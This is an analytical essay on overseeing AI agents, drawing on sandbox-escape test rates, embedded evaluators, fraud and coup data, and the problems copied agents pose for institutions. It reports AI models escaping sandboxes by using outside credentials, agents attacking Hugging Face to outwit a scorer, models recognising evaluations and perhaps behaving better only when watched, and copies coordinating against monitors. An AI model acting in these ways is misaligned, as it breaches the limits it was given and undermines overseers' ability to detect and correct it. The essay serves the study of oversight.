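Anthropic has reported a large drop in how often its models, when tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, but the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 did it in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, did it in 3.3%.

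A twelvefold fall suggests that developers can make models much less inclined to leave a sandbox, but the sandbox is still necessary. If a thousand agents found a similar opening and behaved as Mythos 5.2 did in the test, about 31 of them would use it. The Hugging Face agents showed that a few agents can quickly tell the rest about an opening.

The result is also hard to interpret because models often suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

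A model that rarely leaves the sandbox overall might do so far more often when it doesn't suspect a test. If a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and behaves perfectly in all of them, but leaves the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios overall, it must leave in about 78% of the scenarios where it suspects nothing. If suspicion has no effect on its behaviour, the rate is 3.1% whether or not it suspects a test. The 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may still act as though the situation is real. The 78% figure is therefore an extreme case, not an estimate, though we can't rule it out from the sandbox score alone.

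Suspecting a test doesn't reliably make models behave well, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a scorer would grade them, and their efforts to outwit it led to the attack.

Logs of ordinary work are probably better evidence than tests, because the tasks in them are real. A model that has learned to behave well whenever someone might be watching could still mislead overseers, but only by passing up many real opportunities to misbehave. The companies own these logs, which is one reason outside evaluators want to work inside the companies.

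### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive information.

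These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether, though Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report.

Anthropic redacted a great deal from a more ambitious report that METR published on 5 November, about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic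 removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR about what it means.

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised similar "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower and vary between the four organisations.

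| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
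| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

OpenAI can ask evaluators to redact confidential information. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish. Such delays are normal in computer security, since publishing a vulnerability before it is fixed helps attackers. The delay becomes a problem if the company can keep extending it.

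Some of the evaluators negotiated useful protections. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

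Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for the work. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report, so people who can delay a model's release will see the evidence even if the public never does.

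Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. This matters because the Hugging Face warning signs were lost between teams, and an outsider would be most likely to notice such a gap in conversations among staff. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

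### How they compare with bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In the United States, resident examiners work in the largest banks all year, reading internal records and questioning staff. METR's people at Anthropic do something similar, and the comparison is fair with respect to access.

Bank examiners have legal authority that METR lacks. They work for the government, and the law entitles them to see the bank's records. The bank cannot send them away or edit their findings, and their agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR can do its work only while Anthropic agrees to it, and cannot order Anthropic to do anything. But METR can tell the public what it concluded, while the law keeps most bank examination reports secret. Embedded evaluators rely on publicity for some of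 the influence that bank examiners get from their legal powers, which is why redactions matter so much.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Accountants with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

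METR's report on the Hugging Face incident supports part of this criticism. METR knew that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and it acknowledges that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an examiner with a legal right to enter would not have had to consider whether companies would invite outsiders back.

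Legal authority doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Bank examiners also have settled rules on capital and accounting to measure a bank against, and a law alone could not give AI evaluators an equivalent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, though the essay gives a personal view. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, and wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards.

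An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers of frontier AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Although the audits will be compulsory, developers will still hire their own auditors.

### Models near the permitted limit

The UK AI Security Institute has found that monitorability, meaning how well overseers can tell what a model is doing and why, is declining as frontier models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. A legal ceiling on capability, enforced through compute caps and ability tests, would not necessarily stop this decline, because two equally capable models may differ greatly in how much of their reasoning people can read. A developer could stay under the ceiling for years while its models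 became steadily harder to oversee.

The chance of detecting a harmful plan could depend heavily on how well reviewers recognise harmful acts. If reviewers check half of a system's acts and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they see, a plan that requires ten harmful acts has a 0.6% chance of going undetected. If they recognise only 40%, the chance rises to about 11%.

Regulators could make a model's permissions depend on its monitorability (how well people can oversee its reasoning) as well as its ability. A model with readable reasoning might get internet access and long assignments, while an equally able but opaque one stayed in a tighter sandbox and needed human approval more often. Developers would then have a commercial reason to keep their models' reasoning readable. The rule would need a good measure of monitorability, though, and a model can write out plausible reasoning that has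 little to do with how it reached its answer.

The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to set the ceiling just below the point at which a single typical copy becomes dangerous. The model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and even the later GPT-6 Astra could not do Epoch AI's office work as well as its staff. An AI system evidently doesn't have to be good at most jobs to break out of a sandbox, especially with hundreds of others helping. OpenAI found that the agents driving the incident had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. A test of one copy with an ordinary reasoning budget might have missed the danger, so models near the ceiling need testing in large groups and with generous resources.

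Developers also need safeguards that act quickly. In July, the agents had a new message board on the same day that OpenAI finished its repairs, and the company now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. These systems must be able to pause a run without waiting for a person, and developers must accept that some pauses will be false alarms.

Deciding how much credit a model should get for behaving well is harder. A cautious regulator would focus on what the model could do if it tried to misbehave, given the safeguards around it, and would mostly ignore how rarely it misbehaves in tests it may have recognised. The fall from 39% to 3.1% would then count for little. But giving no credit for good behaviour would remove one of the incentives to train better-behaved models. One reasonable compromise would be to reduce the checks on reversible actions when a model tests well, but keep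 the approval rules for irreversible ones.

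## How institutions restrain capable people

Developers contain AI agents by limiting what the agents can access. Societies contain prisoners in a similar way, but let most adults move around freely, own dangerous tools and hold positions of trust. A pharmacist could poison customers, and an accountant could empty the firm's bank account. Very few do, partly because they don't want to and partly because the law, their employers and their colleagues make it too risky. People who want to govern human-level AI hope that similar institutions can help restrain it. Whether they can depends on why institutions succeed in restraining people and how often they fail.

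### Rough equality

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people differ in strength and cleverness, but not by enough to make anyone safe. The weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Since nobody can count on winning, everybody has a reason to accept an authority that keeps the peace.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a case without this equality, in which rational creatures lived among humans but were so weak that they could never resist mistreatment or make anyone regret it. He thought humans ought to be kind to these creatures, but that rules of justice and property would not apply between the two groups. Humans might be similarly weak compared with a superintelligence.

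In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people as approximately equal. Nobody is strong enough to dominate the others alone for long, since "even the strongest must sleep at times". People who want to survive therefore do better under a system of mutual forbearance, in which each person gives up attacking others and is safer in return. Some will try to enjoy that safety while breaking the rules, so the system also needs organised punishment. Hart thought the main purpose of punishment was to assure people who obey willingly that cheats won't take advantage of them. He did not think fear of punishment was the normal reason for obeying.

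Punishment works only if the people who support the rules are together stronger than those likely to break them. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that people's strengths add up. If one person has a strength of 10 and a hundred neighbours have 4 each, the strong person could beat any one neighbour, but any three could win together. If the strong person had a strength of 1,000, all hundred neighbours together would lose. They would have to accept that person's protection on the best terms they could get, as Hart expected in a world of very unequal people.

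In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) analysed AI with the jungle, a model by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which the weak cannot join forces. Everyone has a rank, and anyone can seize everything that a lower-ranked person owns without losing anything in the fight. The neighbour with a strength of 10 would therefore rob all hundred of the others one by one. It follows almost immediately from these assumptions that an AI system ends up with all resources if it outranks every human and always has a use for more.

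Most human societies are unlike the jungle because people join forces. A police force is a standing alliance against anyone who breaks the law, and a victim can call on it without being strong or popular. Much of what institutions do is organise such alliances in advance, so that a would-be tyrant has to face everyone else together.

Gans also considers an AI system that must use resources to gain power. It keeps doing so as long as the extra resources it could seize are worth more than those it uses. But if the system can gain power only by switching on a second, specialised AI, Gans concludes that it would leave the second AI off. The second AI would be stronger and could keep everything for itself, so the first would face the same control problem as humans. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the first AI being unable to improve itself directly while keeping its original goals,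 and Gans leaves open whether that is true.

Rules that rough equality makes enforceable can still be unfair. Hart pointed out that a dominant group can use the law to hold down everyone else, as slave-owners did. Such a regime may last a long time despite the threat of revolt. Legal systems are more stable when they protect the vital interests of everyone they restrain, because most people then have a reason to want them to survive.

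### Delegating to someone who knows more

People have to delegate work to others whom they can't fully watch or understand. Economists study this as the relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out and may have different aims or better information. A patient is a surgeon's principal, and shareholders are a chief executive's principals.

The principal may not know what the agent knows or what the agent does. Before they are hired, applicants may have hidden information, since they know better than the employer whether they are competent or intend to steal. Once hired, they may take hidden actions, such as working slowly or favouring a friend's company when placing orders. An employer can respond to hidden information by checking references, and to hidden actions by paying for results or watching the work.

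Paying for results is expensive when results depend heavily on luck. Suppose a project succeeds 90% of the time if the agent works hard and 60% of the time otherwise, and that hard work costs the agent the equivalent of $10. Working hard raises the agent's expected pay by only 30% of the bonus for success, so the bonus must be at least $33 to make the effort worthwhile. The principal pays about $30 on average for $10 worth of effort. If hard work raised the chance of success only from 85% to 90%, the bonus would have to be $200. If a supervisor could see the effort directly, the principal could pay $10 for it, so monitoring is most valuable when results are a poor measure of effort.

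Bonuses also encourage agents to neglect whatever the principal does not measure. A bank that pays staff for each new account may get accounts that no customer asked for. Monitoring has a similar weakness, since an agent can choose to do good work only where the supervisor looks.

Gans describes controlling a superintelligence as a version of the principal–agent problem, but does not expect economists' remedies to solve it, because they work imperfectly even among people and cannot rule out a disaster. The only sure way to prevent harm by a powerful agent is not to delegate to it. Employers accept imperfect remedies because a bad employee can usually do only limited damage, and the same reasoning could apply to a human-level AI system if its overseers kept the possible damage small.

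### When punishment deters

The economist Gary Becker proposed a simple condition for deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). A rational offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected punishment, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. If G is the gain, p the chance of punishment and F the size of the penalty, punishment deters the crime when:

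p × F > G

Suppose an employee could gain 100 by stealing, the employer detects 20% of thefts, and the penalty is 600. The expected punishment is 0.2 × 600 = 120, so the theft isn't worthwhile. If the employer cut back on inspections and detected only 15%, the expected punishment would be 90 and the theft would be worthwhile.

A harsher penalty can in principle offset a low chance of detection. If 5% of offences are detected, a penalty more than 20 times the gain would make offending unprofitable on average. But a fine cannot take more than the offender owns, and harsh penalties do little to deter people who are sure they won't get caught. Some people also don't care what happens to them. Hart observed that a system of rules would be impossible among devils who were ready to destroy others at any cost to themselves.

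Becker's condition assumes that the punisher will still be there after the crime. This is true of most thefts, because a thief who gets away with the money has not abolished the police. It is false of a successful coup, where the formula for Carlsmith's dishonest employee applies instead. For a plotter who gets no satisfaction from the present job and has no qualms, an attempt with a chance of success s is worthwhile when:

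s > F / (G + F)

With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 600, the plotter needs an 86% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. But someone who takes over a country gains far more than a thief. If the gain is 10,000 and the penalty is still 600, a 6% chance is enough.

Harsher penalties do little to deter someone whose plot to take over is almost certain to succeed, just as they would do little to deter a superintelligence. Institutions can't rely on punishment alone to prevent a takeover. They have to make success unlikely by ensuring that no person or small group controls everything a takeover would require.

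### Safeguards against insiders

Organisations combine several safeguards because each deals with a different way in which trust can fail. Some of the best data on how well they work comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026). It covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. ACFE members investigated every case, so the study leaves out undiscovered frauds. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) examines why safeguards failed in rarer and more dangerous cases, including thefts of nuclear material.

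Vetting deals with hidden information by keeping out people already known to be dishonest, but most fraudsters have no record to find. In the ACFE study, 88% had never been charged with fraud. When employers ran background checks on future fraudsters, 88% of the checks raised no concerns, and the employers hired the other 12% despite the concerns raised.

People can also change after they are hired. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant in Podolsk, Russia. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Bunn and Sagan point out that even people of good character can be coerced.

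Dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action, protects against a single bad or careless insider. If one employee in a hundred would steal given the chance, both members would be willing in only about one in 10,000 randomly chosen pairs. This estimate assumes that the two don't influence each other and that nobody can put pressure on both. The Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to act together to open its vault, but in 2004 robbers took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. In the ACFE study, 49% of frauds involved two or more people, sometimes including outsiders such as suppliers. The median loss was $55,000 with one fraudster, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more.

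Audits deal with hidden action by examining it afterwards. Organisations that carried out surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 per fraud and took 8 months to find it, compared with $149,000 and 16 months for those that didn't. Better management may explain part of the difference, since a company that arranges surprise audits is probably careful in other ways. But surprise plausibly matters too, because a fraudster who knows the date of an audit can tidy the books first. Compulsory holidays similarly make fraud harder to hide, because some frauds need constant attention and a colleague who takes over for two weeks may notice that the figures don't add up.

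An audit can miss a theft that stays below its margin of error. Smirnov later told interviewers that he took the uranium in small amounts over several months because the plant's accounts allowed for small losses in processing. Repeated checks ought to catch such gradual theft, but each of these checks allowed for the same losses.

Separation of powers is meant to keep people from judging their own conduct. A constitution divides authority among a legislature, an executive and the courts, and a company has its auditors report to the board rather than to the managers they audit. The ACFE figures suggest why this separation is needed.

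| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median time before detection | Employer dismissed them | Employer did not punish them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employees | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Managers | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owners and executives | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

Executives handle more money, which probably explains some of the difference in losses, but not why they were six times as likely as other staff to go unpunished. Fraud examiners blamed 19% of all frauds mainly on someone overriding an existing control, which senior people are usually best placed to do.

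Leaders can also override safeguards that protect them. In 1984, after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. Gandhi refused because doing so would have undermined her claim to be secular, and two of the bodyguards assassinated her. Guards are themselves insiders, and according to one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, they committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

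Courts settle disputed accusations and enforce the outcome, so that justice doesn't depend on whether the victim is stronger than the offender. They also protect innocent people, which is fairer and helps deterrence, because punishing more people deters crime only if the punishment falls mostly on the guilty. If honest employees in the earlier example face a 5% chance of being punished by mistake, stealing raises the chance of punishment only from 5% to 20%. The extra expected punishment then falls to 0.15 × 600 = 90, which is less than the gain of 100 from stealing.

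Only about 39% of the frauds in the ACFE cases ended in a conviction. Employers referred 54% of the cases to the police, down from 69% in the 2008 edition, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction. Of the employers who did not refer their case, 35% said they feared bad publicity. An AI company that discovers its own system misbehaving may stay silent for the same reason.

Whistleblowing can expose misconduct that formal checks were not designed to find, or that the people running those checks are hiding. In the ACFE data, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, more than any other method and nearly three times as many as internal audits. Employees supplied more than half of the tips. Conspirators have to worry about every colleague who might notice something, including people with no official role in security.

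Warnings only help if someone acts on them. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, spent years telling colleagues and superiors that suicide bombing was justified, and then killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. Every official evaluation of him had been positive. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and the army was short of psychiatrists. OpenAI's early warnings about its agents' message board got lost in a somewhat similar way, though more because people failed to pass on information than because they were reluctant to use it.

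The overall record is good enough for business but not for nuclear security. A typical fraud in the ACFE study went undetected for a year, and fraud examiners estimate, without measuring it directly, that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud. Companies survive this because the median fraud costs only $104,000. Bunn and Sagan found that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Smirnov stole far too little uranium for a bomb, but an institution that guards such material cannot rely on learning from a few large losses each year.

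### Armies that obey civilians

In most countries, the army could defeat the government, yet many armies have obeyed civilians for generations. This is probably the closest human example of a weaker party governing a stronger one. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the dilemma in *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996). A country needs armed forces strong enough to protect it, but forces that strong can also threaten it.

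In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver analysed civilian leaders as principals and military officers as their agents. The officers know more about war and may disagree with the civilians about how to fight. They can do what the civilians want or "shirk", which for Feaver includes dragging their feet and quietly pursuing their own policies. Civilians respond with inspections, budgets, control over promotions, and the threat of dismissal or court martial. Officers are more likely to comply when they expect civilians to detect and punish shirking. Samuel Huntington had earlier put more weight on professional values, which lead officers to regard politics as none of their business.

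Neither method always works. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They define a coup as an illegal, open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Bolivia had 23 of the attempts between 1950 and 1984, while Europe had fewer than 3% of the total.

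The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses a broader definition and covers 1945 to early 2026. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. In both datasets, about half of attempts succeed. At those odds, the threat of punishment is a weak deterrent for anyone who badly wants to rule, so countries with secure civilian governments have to stop coups before they start.

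Institutions can restrain a general because a general can't overpower the government alone. A coup needs thousands of soldiers to follow illegal orders, and each soldier has to judge whether the others will. Suppose a coup needs five commanders, who choose independently. If each has an 80% chance of joining, there is a 33% chance that all five join. If doubts about the plot reduce each commander's chance to 50%, the chance that all five join falls to 3%. Any commander whom the plotters approach might also report them. Once a coup has begun, its success depends on whether the plotters can convince others that they will win, according to Wikipedia's *Coup d'état*.

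Governments divide their forces so that no one commander controls all the weapons. A ruler may, for example, keep a presidential guard or a strong police force outside the army's chain of command. The drawback is that units that distrust each other tend to fight badly in a war. Governments also rotate soldiers between posts, which makes it harder for a commander to build a personal following.

Coups have become rarer. An updated version of the same data, cited in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, lists 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024. Compared with the earlier count, this implies about 18 in the fourteen years after 2010, or a little over one a year, down from nearly four a year before. GZERO Media's *Coups ain't what they used to be* attributes the decline partly to the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers lost interest in backing military takeovers. Civilian control therefore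 depends on outside conditions as well as on the design of a country's institutions, and those conditions could change back.

### Corporations and states

Law also governs organisations that can do far more than any individual. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) described corporations as artificial intelligent agents that already share the world with people, and argued that society must make them behave responsibly. A large aircraft manufacturer can design a much better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. If the law can restrain such a company, perhaps it can restrain capable AI as well.

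In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenged the usual argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. The argument holds that AI systems will pursue goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that superior ability will let them take control. Grace replaced "AI" with "corporation" in each step. The steps seemed to hold about as well, but few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity. Grace concluded that the argument proves too much unless it identifies a relevant difference between corporations and AI.

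Grace also argued that people owe their power mostly to society and very little to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system somewhat cleverer than any human would still need money, allies and permission to act, and society could withhold them. This is a good reason to think that institutions could restrain one human-level system, but a weaker reason to think they could restrain a very large number of them. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI labour matters.

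In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argued that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. Each employs a small fraction of the world's people, and its employees only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate. They added that AI developers, by contrast, will keep building more capable systems. A legal ceiling on capability would remove part of this objection, but it would not by itself limit how many systems people run.

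Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* describes in more detail what makes corporations governable. Corporations are superhuman mainly at work that many people can do in parallel. They think no faster than their staff, and their strategy is often no better than their smartest employee's. The chess champion Garry Kasparov, for example, beat a large group of people who voted on their moves. Competitors and regulators can therefore usually understand what a corporation is doing.

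The law can also punish the people inside a corporation. An executive may turn down a profitable crime because the company would get the profit and the executive would go to prison. To assassinate a rival's chief executive, a company would have to find employees willing to take that risk. The ACFE figures show that this pressure weakens near the top of an organisation but doesn't disappear. If an AI system could run perfectly cooperative copies of itself, there would be no such conflict between the group and its members.

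*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues against Grace that corporations are the wrong comparison, since the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful. The objection is fair, and it makes the historical record look worse. Governments can usually overpower corporations, but no higher authority could reliably stop the governments that started world wars and killed millions of their own citizens.

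Hart used relations between states to illustrate what happens without approximate equality. For centuries, states differed so much in strength that organised punishment was impossible, and international law did not cover the issues that states considered vital. Hart left open whether nuclear weapons might even out the differences if every state had them.

Within its own borders, a state is easier to restrain because it acts through people. A president who ignores a court ruling still needs police officers, clerks and soldiers to carry out illegal orders, and can fail if enough of them refuse. Corporations depend on their staff in the same way, and more than half of the tips that expose fraud come from employees. If AI agents took over most of those jobs, there would be fewer people to deter with legal penalties and fewer who might refuse illegal orders or report what they had seen.

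## Whether the same institutions work on groups of AI agents

The institutions that restrain people depend on certain facts about them. A person can be in only one place, works at about the same pace as a supervisor, and usually differs in temperament from colleagues. An imprisoned offender has no copy outside who can continue the offense. None of this holds for AI agents, even if each agent is no better at its job than a skilled employee.

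### Copying and speed

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a human-level model. Each copy works ten times as fast as a skilled person and runs for all 168 hours of the week, while a person works 40. Together they do the work of:

100,000 × 10 × (168 / 40) = 4,200,000 people

This is roughly twice the workforce of Walmart, the world's largest private employer. Between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, each copy would do nearly sixteen weeks of human work.

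The figure is an upper estimate, because some work can't be hurried. If a tenth of the time a job takes is spent waiting for deliveries or replies from people, doing the rest ten times as fast makes the whole job only about 5.3 times as fast. The total then falls to 2.2 million people.

Coordination also takes effort. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game, and every game was bad. But when 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security holes in 15 software projects, they found 266. Searching for security holes is much easier to split into separate jobs than building a game, so the multiplication is probably a better guide to how well a population of agents could hack than to how well it could run a company.

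Human overseers can't check this much work, so other AI systems would have to do most of the checking. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, checking everything the 100,000 copies do would take 420,000 people, and even a 10% sample would take 42,000.

A single human-level system that wants power has to find allies, so Grace's argument that society could withhold money and permission applies to it fairly well. In a population of such systems, each one already has potential allies in the others. The person with a strength of 10 lost to any three weaker neighbours because only the neighbours could join forces, but copies of a model can join forces too. Overseers therefore have to control how many copies exist and how they communicate, as well as what each copy can do.

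### Shared dispositions

Copies of a model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and come from different companies, but it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would.

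Many human safeguards depend on people making different mistakes. Three reviewers who each catch 80% of harmful acts together miss only 0.8% if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that they are copies of one model and reach the same verdict for the same reason in half of all cases. They then miss 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%, thirteen times as many. If they always agree, they miss 20%, the same as a single reviewer.

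The same applies to disloyalty. If each of 100,000 people independently has a 1% chance of joining a plot, the number who join will almost always be close to 1,000. With 100,000 identical copies of an AI in identical circumstances, there might be a 99% chance that none joins and a 1% chance that all do. The average is 1,000 plotters in both cases. A police force could prepare for the first case, but in the second it would face either no plot or an overwhelming one.

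### Rough equality and identity

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask how a just society should treat AI systems that count as persons. They don't think current systems qualify. They doubt that artificial persons would be roughly equal to humans, and their reasons apply to any capable AI, whatever its moral status.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from the philosopher John Rawls's view, similar to Hart's, that people need and can sustain rules of justice when nobody can dominate the rest and others can unite to block anyone's plans. They trace this rough equality to facts about human bodies. People are vulnerable, they die, and they can't be in two places at once. An AI system with only human-level abilities could easily split into many agents, last indefinitely, and exist in numbers limited only by the available computers. They conclude that whether it would be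 roughly equal to a person is "an open question".

Whether the same institutions work on groups of AI agents still depends partly on people, who own the computers and can ration them. Governments might therefore deliberately maintain rough equality between humans and AI agents, much as they limit private armies. This would be more fragile than the natural equality Hart described, which rests on human limits, such as the need for sleep, that nobody has to enforce.

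Rawls also assumed that people need one another. AI systems need electricity and chips, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this creates enough mutual dependence to give AI systems a reason to cooperate on fair terms. AI systems would depend heavily on people as long as people run the power stations and chip factories, but less so if AI agents took over those jobs.

Sanctions also require someone to decide who the offender is. An AI system may split into copies, merge them again, or return to an earlier saved version. If one copy of a thousand commits a fraud, deleting it may not affect the other 999, which may go on pursuing the same goal. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists the difficulty of attributing conduct to particular agents as an open problem in adapting rules against cartels. Reputation has the same weakness, because an agent that can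 restart under a new name has little reason to protect the old one. Tying each agent to a legally responsible owner would help.

### What overseers gain

Some of the differences make AI agents easier to govern than people. An employer can't record everything an employee reads, writes and does, but a developer can do this for an agent. Investigators who have intact logs and time to read them can reconstruct a conspiracy from its first message without relying on witnesses.

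Overseers can also repeat a test under the same conditions. A company can't present an accountant with the same temptation a thousand times and erase the memory of each attempt, but it can do this with a model, then change one rule and see what difference it makes. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes using this approach to compare matched populations of agents under different institutions. The effect of a single law is hard to isolate by comparing real countries because their people and histories differ too. The main limitation of testing models this way is that they may recognise the test.

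If a developer finds a fault, retraining may correct it in every copy at once, which a police academy cannot do for its officers. But a failed correction would also reach every copy, and *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour and left a false impression of safety.

Finally, a developer can suspend agents immediately, without a trial or a prison. This doesn't work on stolen copies that run on somebody else's computers. And if one model did the work of 4.2 million people in hospitals, banks and power companies, suspending it would disrupt them like a general strike without warning, and the people in charge might hesitate too long. Users could reduce the disruption by keeping a second, unrelated model ready to take over essential work.

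### Explicit rules and sanctions

The Institutional AI research programme tries to restrain agents through rules outside the model. Pierucci and colleagues describe a "governance graph", a public list of the states an agent can be in, such as active, fined or suspended. It also sets out the evidence needed to move an agent between states, what each penalty is and how the agent can return to good standing. They favour this approach partly because agents that each do what their owners want may together still harm everyone else, for example by fixing prices. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this harm.

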